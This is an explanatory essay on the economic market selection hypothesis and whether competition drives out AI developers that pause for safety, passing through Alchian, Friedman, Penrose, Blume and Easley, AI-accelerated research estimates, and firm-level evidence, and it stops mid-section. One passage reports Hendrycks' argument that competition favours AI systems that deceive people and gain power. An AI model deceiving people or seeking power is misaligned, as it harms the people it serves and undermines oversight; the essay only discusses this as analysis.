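# The market selection hypothesis and whether markets weed out cautious AI developers

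## The selection argument and the claim about AI developers

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximise profit, leaving only firms that act as if they did. Strictly, a profit-maximising firm picks the policy with the highest expected payments to its owners, with later payments discounted. Few managers make that calculation, but most economic models assume that all of them do. Since the early 1950s, economists have used the hypothesis to defend this assumption. They argue that firms that stray too far from the best policy lose money and close, so the survivors fit the model whatever their managers were thinking. The best-known statements of the hypothesis are by Armen Alchian of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 1950, and Milton Friedman of the University of Chicago, in 1953.

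Some arguments about artificial intelligence now use similar reasoning. Some AI companies are willing to pause, which means temporarily halting the training, internal use or release of a model for safety reasons. Call a company cautious if it will stop training, withhold a model or withdraw one on safety grounds even when this reduces its profit. If competition removes firms that give up profit, then it should remove cautious developers too, leaving only companies that never stop for safety reasons at the frontier (the highest capability anyone has reached). How much of this follows depends on the version of the economic argument used, and the versions differ more than their shared name suggests.

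### Alchian's version

Alchian wrote during a dispute over how businessmen set prices. Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had argued in 1939 that businessmen use a rule of thumb based on full cost and ignore the marginal calculations in textbooks. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, follows the dispute to 1946, when Richard Lester thought the textbook theory was wrong because businessmen do not reason in marginal terms, and Fritz Machlup defended it because he thought they do. Alchian recalled much later that both positions had seemed irrelevant to him.

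Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that no one can follow the instruction "maximise profit", a point he took from the economist Gerhard Tintner. Under uncertainty, each action has a spread of possible results, and the spreads of different actions overlap. One action may have a higher average but a wider spread than another, so it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. No one can tell which firm made the most until afterwards.

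Alchian focused on firms' results rather than their decisions. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. Firms survive if they make money and disappear if they make losses. Their motives don't matter, since a firm that profits by accident is as safe as one that profits by design. A firm also only has to do better than its actual competitors, not meet an ideal standard. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

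His main illustration has thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by car on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and an economist who knows which one can predict where the cars will be after a day's driving. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed route. In a second example, wages rise and every employer tells a surveyor that he has not adjusted his workforce. The average ratio of labour to capital in the industry falls anyway, because the firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. Both examples show selection, in which the make-up of the group changes while each member's policy stays the same, as opposed to adaptation, in which the make-up changes because members alter their own policies.

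Alchian attributed much of firms' survival to luck. He borrowed a model from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. A company that has lasted a century may therefore owe its age to chance alone, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started.

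Alchian thought that real managers, unlike coin-tossers, copy what has visibly worked for others. He explained conventional mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets this way. Some managers copy badly and discover something new by accident. Managers also experiment, but trial and error leads to the best policy only if a firm can compare each trial with the alternatives and can reach that policy without first doing worse. Alchian thought the evidence for either condition was very poor. He illustrated the second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can reach the top of one rock without ever reaching the top of the mound.

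### From positive profit to maximum profit

Stephen Enke, the UCLA colleague who had urged Alchian to write up his idea, extended the argument in 1951. He expected that where firms compete actively, rather than forming "a number of isolated monopolies", the only firms to survive in the long run would be those that had "almost or completely" optimised, by luck or by skill, and so earned normal profits (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). Normal profit is the return just sufficient to keep capital in the business.

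Suppose three firms make the same product at unit costs of 90, 95 and 99, including a normal return on capital, and the price is 100. All three pass Alchian's test. If the lowest-cost firm expands, or newcomers copy it, until the price drops to 90, the other two lose 5 and 9 on every unit and must close or change. If π is a firm's profit above the normal return, survival requires π ≥ 0. Strong competition pushes the highest π in the industry down to zero, so only firms that earn this maximum still pass Alchian's test.

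The argument works only if some firm is already following the best policy. If no firm had found a way to produce at 90, the price would have stopped falling at 95, and the firm with costs of 95 would have survived. Alchian recognized this, writing that what counts is the set of actions that firms have actually tried. He also rejected the shortcut of assuming perfect competition, under which positive profit and maximum profit are the same. He thought this hid an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption".

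Friedman used the idea differently, to defend judging a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. His best-known example is the expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he could solve the equations of motion. Friedman believed this because players who could not reach essentially the same result "would not in fact be expert billiard players", in the passage that Evonomics reprints. He applied the same reasoning to firms, arguing that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximisation, in the words that Blume and Easley quote, because the hypothesis sums up the conditions for survival. *A Tale of Two Classics* points out that Friedman's examples mix different processes. The leaves of a tree sit as if they had computed the best exposure to sunlight because of genetic evolution, while the billiard player's skill comes from practice.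 Friedman relied on the elimination of rivals only in the case of the firm.

The difference between the two men's views is easy to miss, and commentators still disagree about it. Levallois reads Alchian as letting economists proceed as if firms maximised, if competition is intense enough. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit* says he made no such argument. Alchian's 1950 paper is closer to the second reading. He expected to predict which way an industry would move when wages or taxes changed, but he doubted that it would reach the optimum.

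*Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, a student paper by Garcia Gojon (2023), roughly estimates how often this kind of selection leads to maximum profit. Two firms choose at random among nine combinations of inputs and outputs. A firm that makes a loss closes and is replaced by a newcomer that also chooses at random, while a firm that at least breaks even keeps its combination for good. In the long run, both firms end up at maximum profit in only 16% of cases; in the rest, they settle on something worse. The set-up favours this result because no entrant can arrive to undercut a mediocre survivor. The model therefore shows what Alchian's filter achieves without the pressure from entrants that Enke relied on.

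Whether a firm that deliberately gives up profit can survive depends on the version of the selection argument. Under Alchian's version, the firm survives as long as it remains profitable against its actual rivals, so a sacrifice matters only if it eliminates that profit. Friedman's version, taken literally, implies that any sacrifice eventually drives the firm out of the market.

### Penrose's objection

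Edith Penrose, an economist who had studied under Machlup, attacked the biological side of the argument in 1952. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, distinguishes two of her complaints, one of which concerned explanation. An analogy explains something only if the two things compared have enough in common, and Penrose thought that firms and organisms do not, because people run firms deliberately. She objected that biological analogies suggest explanations that do not depend on "the conscious willed decisions of human beings" (quoted in Liberty Fund, 2017). The striving for profit is such a decision, and she thought that no theory of the firm could do without it.

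Her other complaint was political. She wrote that attributing the fate of firms to laws of nature draws attention away from ethics and public policy and gives the outcome an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability". She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business the survival of the fittest and compared it to a prize rose, which a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it.

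Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added because readers of an early draft found it helpful. He was right about this, since neither the example of the Chicago travellers nor the point that firms fail when they run out of money depends on biology. Penrose had also argued that an economist who can tell which firms will survive must know how to make a profit. Alchian answered that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a given case. Penrose raised a stronger objection in her rejoinder the same year. As Garcia Gojon summarises it, the selection argument reaches the textbook results only if competition is intense, and Alchian's model of random action does not explain why it would be. Someone has to want the business enough to take it from the incumbent. Penrose later became more sympathetic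 to evolutionary economics, but the question of where competitive pressure comes from does not depend on the analogy and remained after the dispute ended.

### What any selection process needs

Without the biology, a selection argument still has to supply four things.

The firms must differ in the relevant trait, since selection among identical firms changes nothing. The difference must affect some payoff, which in Alchian's case is profit. The payoff must in turn affect a firm's size or survival. Blume and Easley describe two ways this can happen that economists have studied. A firm may pay for its growth out of retained earnings, the profit it keeps instead of distributing to its owners, or it may depend on outside investors, who can refuse to fund a firm that does badly. The trait must also last long enough for the payoff to reach the firms that have it.

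The travellers from Chicago satisfy all four conditions. They are on different roads, only one road has petrol, a car without petrol stops, and nobody changes roads. Without the last condition, the prediction fails, since drivers who switch roads when their petrol runs low may all get through. Sidney Winter made a related objection in his 1964 dissertation, that Alchian had not distinguished single actions from the rules that produce them. The distinction matters because selection cannot act on a lucky action that the firm does not repeat.

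Friedman assumes the channel and the persistence when he uses the argument. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who rely on such a process should model it.

### The claim about AI developers

Applied to companies that build AI, the argument has four premises.

1. Pausing costs a developer profit or competitive position.
2. The loss reduces the developer's means of staying at the frontier, such as money, computing power and researchers.
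3. The loss accumulates, so that the developer falls further behind over time.
4. The developers that remain, or that enter, are less cautious than the one that fell behind.

The conclusion is that the frontier will in time consist of developers that do not pause.

Premise 1 concerns the payoff, which is profit, and premise 2 concerns the channel through which selection works, which is the means to compete. A developer can lose one without the other. If investors cover the cost of a pause, the developer loses profit but can still compete. A developer that loses two key researchers to a rival may be less able to compete, even with no visible drop in profit.

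Premise 3 matters more than its length suggests, because a single delay does not make a cautious developer fall steadily further behind. Suppose that two developers each double their resources every year and that one of them stops growing for three months. If it then resumes at the old rate, it has about 84% of its rival's resources, and it still has about 84% ten years later. The claim requires the relative gap to keep widening, which happens only if the pauses recur or the first loss lowers the developer's growth rate. If it pauses for three months every year, it has half its rival's resources after four years. If its annual growth factor is a tenth lower than its rival's, it has about a third after ten years, and its share tends to zero.

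Premise 4 requires variation and persistence. Frontier developers must differ in their policies on pausing, because if they all have the same policy, a pause only moves business from one cautious company to another. The company that pulls ahead must also stay less cautious once it is in front.

People who make the claim often have different outcomes in mind. A cautious developer may run out of capital and close. Alchian described this outcome, and it is the hardest to bring about, since a second-rate company can pay its bills for decades. The developer may instead fall behind the frontier but remain profitable by selling older or more specialised models, with its safety policy intact but no longer applied to the most capable systems. Or it may stay at the frontier by dropping the policy. The first two outcomes are selection and the third is adaptation. The evidence would be a bankruptcy for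 the first, a fall in the capability rankings for the second, and an amended policy document for the third. These are separate predictions, and a reason to expect one is often no reason to expect another. For example, investors who would never let a large AI company go bankrupt might press it very hard to change its policy. Someone worried about the most capable AI may still regard all three outcomes as equally bad, because each leaves no cautious developer at the frontier.

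### Who has made the claim, and who disputes it

The general worry predates the companies. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described futures in which unguided competition gradually eliminates everything people care about. Beings that use some of their resources for things valuable for their own sake lose ground to beings that use everything for survival and reproduction. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. His argument concerns future minds rather than firms, but it contains premises 1 to 3 in general form.

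The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a wide readership in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". It describes contests in which participants can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who refuse drop out, and the rest end up no better placed than before. In one of his examples, a manufacturer in a highly competitive trade would like to pay his workers more but cannot, because cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. This is Enke's argument from the point of view of the firm with costs of 95, which closes.

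Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection to AI in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). He argued that competition among companies and militaries will favor AI systems that take over human work, deceive people and gain power. In his account, selection acts chiefly on the AI systems, and companies are the environment that selects among them. He argued that a company that declines to deploy the favored systems loses to one that deploys them.

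The fullest endorsement from inside the industry came in July 2026 in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of leading AI companies. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, should that become necessary. According to the statement, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The newsletter writer thezvi, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. Both companies endorsed the letter.

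That sentence describes pressure on a decision and does not predict that anyone will go out of business. Some signatories went further in their own statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure by default rewards "whichever company or country is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk", which is close to a selection argument. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, which describes what companies choose. The signatories are unusually likely to feel the pressure directly, but they also work for the companies whose conduct that pressure would excuse. By one count that thezvi reproduced, they made up roughly 4% of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

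Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for this situation, a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. According to the article, a company that slows down alone risks "commercial, strategic and technological defeat". The article also mentions that OpenAI had just paused its model training after a security breach.

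The researcher Katja Grace had disputed this picture of the payoffs in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022). She objected that people assume a race is unavoidable without checking whether the parties would gain by racing. If building advanced AI quickly is likely enough to kill everyone, including the winner, then a self-interested party may do better by holding back even when others do not, and the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. She also listed technologies, including human cloning, that people have held back from despite apparent incentives to pursue them.

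Her argument about payoffs concerns what it is rational for a developer to want, but Alchian's argument does not depend on what anyone wants. Until the danger arrives, a company that races because it has misjudged that danger can still outgrow one that has judged it correctly. Her list of technologies is more directly relevant to selection, since in each case some party could have continued alone and taken the rewards.

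## How growth out of profits sorts firms

A firm that earns more profit has more to reinvest, so it can grow faster than its rivals and take a larger share of the industry. This is the oldest detailed account of how profit decides which firms survive, and it applies even if no firm goes bankrupt. A firm that grows by 2% a year while its rivals grow by 10% can pay its bills indefinitely and still end up with a negligible share of the industry.

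Sidney Winter studied this channel in 1964 and 1971, and again with Richard Nelson in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They argued that profit maximisers come to dominate the market because their retained earnings grow fastest. According to Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, the 1982 model assumes that prices never change and that every firm can use the same technology. The same policy is therefore the most profitable every year, and the firm that follows it outgrows the rest.

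Suppose a firm has a share s of the industry's capital and multiplies its own capital by g over a year. Its new share is s × g/G, where G is the average growth factor of all the firms, weighted by their shares, so the firm gains share only if g is above G. If two firms start with half the capital each and grow by factors of 1.30 and 1.25, G is 1.275, and after a year the faster firm has about 51% of the capital.

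A firm can therefore pass Alchian's test by making a profit every year and still lose market share every year. Its share falls whenever it grows more slowly than the industry average.

### Returns and patience

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) kept Winter's channel but let prices respond to what firms produce. In their model, workers sell inputs each period and spend what they earn. Each capitalist owns one firm, which buys inputs in one period and sells the output in the next. The firm cannot borrow or raise money from investors, so it can spend only what its owner has left in the business. Each firm has its own rule for turning money into output, which may be a bad one. The owner correctly foresees prices and returns, including the poor returns from a bad rule, and decides each period how much revenue to reinvest and how much to consume.

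In their Theorem 3.1, a firm's survival depends on its owner's discount factor β and its marginal return R. The discount factor is the weight she gives to the next period relative to the present one. The marginal return is what the last dollar invested brings back a period later. If one of two firms has a persistently higher β × R, it eventually holds all of their combined capital.

The proof starts from how the owners save. A sensible owner invests up to the point where a dollar consumed now is worth as much to her as what that dollar would bring in the next period. If v is the value she places on one more dollar of spending, then

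v(now) = β × R × v(next period).

If β × R stays higher for owner A than for owner B by some fixed proportion, the ratio of A's v to B's v shrinks every period and tends to zero. A's v cannot fall to zero, because the economy's finite output limits how much A can consume. B's v must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if B's consumption falls towards zero. B's share of the retained earnings also tends to zero, since otherwise B could use the money to consume more.

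In this model, B's firm never becomes insolvent. B withdraws the money because it would earn too little if left in the firm, and Blume and Easley point out that this is B's best choice.

Suppose firm A returns $1.30 on each dollar and its owners have a discount factor of 0.90, while firm B returns $1.25 and its owners have a discount factor of 0.95. Then β × R is 0.90 × 1.30 = 1.17 for A and 0.95 × 1.25 = 1.1875 for B. B earns less on each dollar but still displaces A, because its owners leave more of the money in the firm. Neither firm could grow this fast forever in a finite economy, but if rising input costs lower both returns in the same proportion, B keeps its advantage.

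A developer that loses profit by pausing could survive in the same way, if its owners took out less than its rivals' owners did. But patience can make up for only a limited loss. Discount factors in the model are below 1, so if rival owners have a factor of 0.90, even extremely patient owners cannot make up for a return more than 10% lower than their rivals'. If rival owners already reinvest nearly everything, patience can make up for almost no difference in returns. The argument also assumes that a firm funds its own growth, but a developer with willing outside investors doesn't have to.

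### How long the sorting takes

Theorem 3.1 describes a limit, and a firm can take a very long time to approach it. In their examples, Blume and Easley give the owners logarithmic utility, under which each owner reinvests the fraction β of revenue. The product β × R is then the factor by which the firm's capital grows. If two firms start with equal shares and grow by factors g₁ and g₂, with g₁ the larger, the slower firm is down to a tenth of the market when (g₁/g₂) raised to the power t equals 9. The time needed is therefore

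t = ln 9 / ln(g₁/g₂).

| Growth factors | Years until the slower firm has a tenth of the market |
|---|---|
| 1.1875 and 1.17 | about 148 |
| 1.30 and 1.25 | about 56 |
| 3 and 2 | between 5 and 6 |

The first row is the example of the patient and impatient owners. Its result holds in the limit, but reaching it would take longer than most companies last.

Fast growth alone does not speed up the sorting, because only the ratio of the two firms' growth factors matters. Firms that grow by factors of 3.12 and 3 also need 56 years. In a young industry, selection is quick only if the firms' growth rates are far apart. A policy on pausing that lowers a developer's growth factor from 1.30 to 1.25 would leave it in business for decades. A policy that lowers the factor from 3 to 2 would reduce the developer's market share from half to about a third after two years and about a quarter after three.

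The formula also assumes that the same firm stays ahead throughout. If a 4% advantage passes from one firm to another every few years, no firm builds a lasting lead. Whether real firms keep their advantages long enough to build one is an empirical question.

### Prices that change the ranking

Koopmans had wanted economists to model the selection process instead of assuming its result, and Nelson and Winter saw a reason that result might not follow. As firms grow and shrink, they change market conditions, and the policy that was most profitable under the old conditions may not be the most profitable under the new ones.

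Blume and Easley built an example in which this happens. Two firms buy the same input. From one unit of it, firm 1 makes 1 unit of good x and 0.1 of good y, and firm 2 makes 1 unit of y and almost no x. Consumers want the two goods together, as they might want printers and ink. If firm 1 has too much capital, it makes so much x that the price of x collapses and firm 1 makes a loss. Firm 2 then has more to spend in the next period, when it floods the market with y.

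These swings persist only if consumers do not readily replace one good with the other. The threshold is an elasticity of substitution of about 0.4, below which a 10% change in relative prices shifts relative quantities by less than 4%. Just below this threshold, the two firms alternate between good and bad periods. As the goods become harder to substitute, the cycles lengthen and finally become chaotic, with firm 1's share of industry spending moving between about 20% and nearly 100%. Both firms always maximise profit given the capital they have, but the economy never reaches the outcome that textbook theory predicts for profit maximisers, so Koopmans was right that economists cannot just assume the end point of the selection process.

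A second example, with four firms, is worse for the hypothesis. Firms 1 and 2 again specialize in one good each. Firms 3 and 4 make more mixed outputs, and they are inefficient because a suitable division of the same input between firms 1 and 2 would yield more of both goods than either firm 3 or firm 4 can. But if the goods are poor enough substitutes for each other, firms 1 and 2 disappear and only the inefficient firms survive.

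Firm 1 makes 1 unit of x and 0.1 of y, while firm 3 makes 0.9 of x and 0.15 of y. When x sells well, firm 1 earns about a ninth more than firm 3. When x is nearly worthless, firm 3 earns 50% more than firm 1 because it has more y to sell. Firm 3 grows more over a full cycle, probably because this second gap is larger.

Firms 1 and 2 would win if they merged, since a single owner would divide the capital between them properly. But in Blume and Easley's simulations of a market held by firms 3 and 4, a newcomer with firm 1's technology loses its money even if it starts with a third of the industry's capital.

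These examples offer a cautious AI developer less protection than they may seem to, because they depend on goods that customers want together. Rival AI models are mostly substitutes, and with close substitutes the economic model settles into a steady state. Nelson and Winter's point is more useful here because it does not depend on cycles. Pausing may be less profitable in a quiet year but more profitable after a serious accident, so a ranking of developers by one year's profits may not last.

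Firms in Blume and Easley's model can also be protected in a simpler way, by being the only producer of a good. If this is true of each of two firms, neither can disappear, however badly it is run, because the price of its good and its return would both rise without limit as its output shrank. A developer has this protection only if no rival sells an acceptable replacement.

### Costs that stay the same as the firm grows

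Theorem 3.1 compares marginal returns, but people who say that one firm is more profitable than another usually mean average returns. To extend the result to average returns, Blume and Easley assume that the firm that fails to maximise profit does not have increasing returns, so its average return does not rise as it grows. A firm with a consistently lower average return than a profit maximiser with equally patient owners will then disappear, whereas without this assumption it may survive.

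The simplest exception is a fixed cost. Suppose that two developers each start with capital of 100, turn each unit of capital into 1.25 a year and reinvest everything. One of them also spends 5 a year on safety testing, however large it grows. Its average return in the first year is 1.20, below its rival's 1.25. But its marginal return is still 1.25, since an extra unit of capital does not require extra testing. As both firms grow, the 5 becomes a shrinking part of the careful developer's budget. That developer is 82% of its rival's size after ten years, and the ratio then levels off at 80%.

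If the testing costs 5% of capital every year, the first-year cost is the same as in the previous case, but the careful developer keeps falling further behind. Its capital grows by a factor of 1.20 a year, against 1.25 for its rival, so it has 66% of its rival's capital after ten years and 29% after thirty.

Whether a firm can bear the fixed cost of 5 also depends on its size, because it needs capital of 20 to avoid shrinking. A developer that starts with 15 shrinks every year and runs out of money in the seventh year. A fixed cost of caution that is a small burden for a large developer can therefore bankrupt a small one. Some safety work probably has a fixed cost, because testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Stopping all of a company's training runs costs a larger company more, because it leaves more computing power and staff idle.

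Increasing returns can also turn a temporary setback into a lasting one. Suppose now that both developers pay the fixed cost, and that a pause has left one with capital of 85 against the other's 100. The smaller developer falls only slightly further behind, from 85% of its rival's size to 81%. If they have 25 and 30 instead, it falls from 83% to 50%, because most of its return goes on the fixed cost. A single pause is therefore much more dangerous for a developer that can barely cover its costs than for one with capital to spare.

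### One delay and repeated delays

Blume and Easley's results support the earlier point that a single pause does not make a developer fall steadily further behind. In one of their corollaries, a profit maximiser displaces an equally patient rival if the rival never does better than it and infinitely often does worse by at least some fixed proportion. A rival that has a bad year every decade, forever, meets this condition, but one that has only a single bad year does not.

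Suppose that each pause lowers a developer's return for the year from 1.30 to 1.20. Its market share then falls from half to a tenth after about 27 pauses. That takes 27 years if it pauses every year and about 270 if it pauses once a decade. The corollary's conclusion is the same in both cases, but only the annual pauses would reduce the developer's share fast enough to concern the people running it.

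The same distinction applies to model capabilities. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, stopping all progress for six weeks lowers a developer's score by 14 × 6/52, or about 1.6 points. If the developer then resumes at its old speed, it stays 1.6 points behind where it would have been. A developer that loses six weeks every year advances by 12.4 points a year instead of 14. After five years it is about 8 points behind, which is thirty weeks of progress.

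For most products, there is little reason to expect a single delay to slow the developer down afterwards. AI may be an exception, because developers use their models to build the next ones.

### When models help to build their successors

The most detailed evidence on this comes from one company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this figure very uncertain and thinks it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

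The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR included unreleased models, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

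METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, though it is very uncertain about that number too. If the pace has doubled, AI use alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. In Winter's channel, profit pays for capacity, which brings in more profit. But the loop that METR describes can run without any sales, since the models that help Anthropic's researchers include some that Anthropic has never released.

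The estimate warrants caution, partly because outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could instead be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

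Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, putting their own productivity gain at up to 12 times. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Even if the doubling is real, it is relative to Anthropic's own past, not to its rivals. If every frontier developer gets the same help from its own models, they all speed up and none gains on the others. A lead widens only if a better model helps its owner more than a slightly worse one helps a rival. METR's figures are consistent with such a difference but do not measure it.

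Suppose this is true, and a developer's speed depends only on how good its own models are. A developer that stops for six weeks then follows the path it would have followed anyway, six weeks late. The delay stays at six weeks, but the gap in index points widens as progress speeds up. Six weeks of progress is 1.6 points at 14 points a year, 3.2 if that pace doubles, and 2.1 or 4.8 at METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 times. The delay would grow in weeks only if the developer also lost something to its rivals by pausing, such as customers or researchers.

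This matters most to people who expect the acceleration to continue. thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, less than a year away. Six weeks could then make a very large difference in capability. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. For now, Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and METR heard that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part.

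How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on what it pauses. If it withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally, it loses revenue but keeps the model's help with research. If it also stops internal use, it loses that help too. By METR's figures, the loss from stopping internal use is growing, because a growing part of the developer's speed comes from the models it would have to switch off. A safety policy that covers only public release may therefore last longer under competition than one that covers internal use, even though some of the dangers arise inside the company.

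Rivals can also narrow a lead by copying, which the calculations above leave out. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive. If he is right, rivals could reproduce at least part of Anthropic's advantage once they knew how it worked. A developer that had fallen behind because of a pause could do the same and make up some of the lost weeks without repeating all of the leader's research.

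## How strongly real markets sort firms by profit

In Winter's account, profitable firms outgrow the rest because they have more to reinvest. Economists have checked this against the records of tens of thousands of firms, most of them manufacturers. They found that firms differ greatly in efficiency and that efficient firms earn more, but that higher profit leads to surprisingly little extra growth.

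### Large gaps in productivity

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on total factor productivity, a producer's output divided by a weighted combination of its labour, capital and materials. Syverson had earlier compared the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity in each narrowly defined US manufacturing industry. On average, the more productive plant made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above 5 in China and India.

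These gaps are a problem for Enke's version of the selection argument. If competition pushed the price down to the lowest cost in the industry, a plant that needed nearly twice the inputs for each unit could not cover its costs. Part of the gap may come from poor measurement, since researchers miss differences in the quality of inputs and usually see a plant's revenue instead of the number of units it sold. But Syverson reports that physical output per unit of input varies even more than revenue per unit of input, because efficient producers tend to charge less.

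The gaps also persist. In the studies that Syverson cites, a producer keeps about 60% to 80% of its lead or deficit from one year to the next. At those rates, about 8% to 33% of the gap remains after five years.

### Which firms close

Less productive producers are more likely to close, and Syverson describes this finding as almost the same in every country, period and industry. But productivity is not the only factor that affects which producers close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), studied US makers of near-identical goods whose quantities and prices they could observe separately.

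Suppose two bakeries use the same inputs. One makes 110 loaves and sells them at $0.90, and the other makes 90 and sells them at $1.10. Each takes in $99, so a researcher who sees only revenue would call them equally productive. But the first bakery is more efficient, while the second has customers who will pay more. According to Foster and colleagues, efficiency and strong demand each help a producer survive, and earlier studies understated both effects by mixing them together. Profitability predicts survival in their data, and a producer can be profitable for either reason.

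New firms seem to follow a different pattern. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that new US firms were more likely to survive if they were more productive than their competitors, but that relative profitability had no significant effect. Perhaps a young firm's current profit is a poor guide to its prospects, because a promising firm may be spending heavily to expand. Even productivity only modestly helped explain which firms closed. Around half of new firms close within five years, so many closures must have other causes.

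### Splitting up an industry's improvement

An industry's average productivity can rise when less productive firms close, but also when continuing firms improve, the better ones gain market share, or productive newcomers enter.

Suppose an industry has three firms, which produce 100, 80 and 50 units per worker and employ 40%, 40% and 20% of the workers. Average output per worker is 82. A year later, the first firm produces 110 units per worker and employs half of the workers. The second still produces 80 but employs only 30%. The third has closed, and a new firm that produces 90 employs the other 20%. The average is now 97, and economists can divide the increase of 15 as follows.

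| Source of the increase | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing firms' own improvement | 0.45 × 10 | 4.5 |
| Shifts of share between continuing firms | 0.1 × 105 − 0.1 × 80 | 2.5 |
| Entry | 0.2 × (90 − 89.5) | 0.1 |
| Exit | 0.2 × (89.5 − 50) | 7.9 |

The first two rows use each continuing firm's average share and average productivity over the two years. The last two compare the newcomer and the closed firm with 89.5, the midpoint between the old and new industry averages. For continuing firms alone, if s is a firm's share and q its productivity, the change in the industry average Q is

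ΔQ = Σ s̄ × Δq + Σ q̄ × Δs,

where Δ means the change over the year and a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum measures adaptation and the second measures selection, a split that biologists make in a similar way with the Price equation.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) applied this formula to 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. The data did not distinguish closed firms from firms with missing records, so the study left out entry and exit. In the median industry, shifts of share between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the US, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany. The rest came from the firms' own improvement. Germany's figure is negative because workers moved, on balance, towards less productive firms.

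Selection was no stronger in the US and the UK than in France, although many economists would expect it to be. No industry had consistently strong or weak selection across the countries. In textiles, shifts in share accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France but had a negative effect in the other three countries. In computers and electronics, they accounted for 51% in the UK and −3% in Germany. These figures give little support to the argument that selection must be strong in AI because AI is a fast-moving, high-technology industry.

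The calculation may understate selection because it uses shares of employment. A firm that automates can win customers while cutting staff, and it would then count as losing share. Dosi and colleagues therefore also looked at sales growth.

### From profit to growth

The most direct test of Winter's channel is whether more profitable firms grow faster. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) tests this on manufacturers with at least 20 employees, in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. It measures productivity as value added per worker, profitability as operating profit divided by sales, and growth as the yearly change in inflation-adjusted sales.

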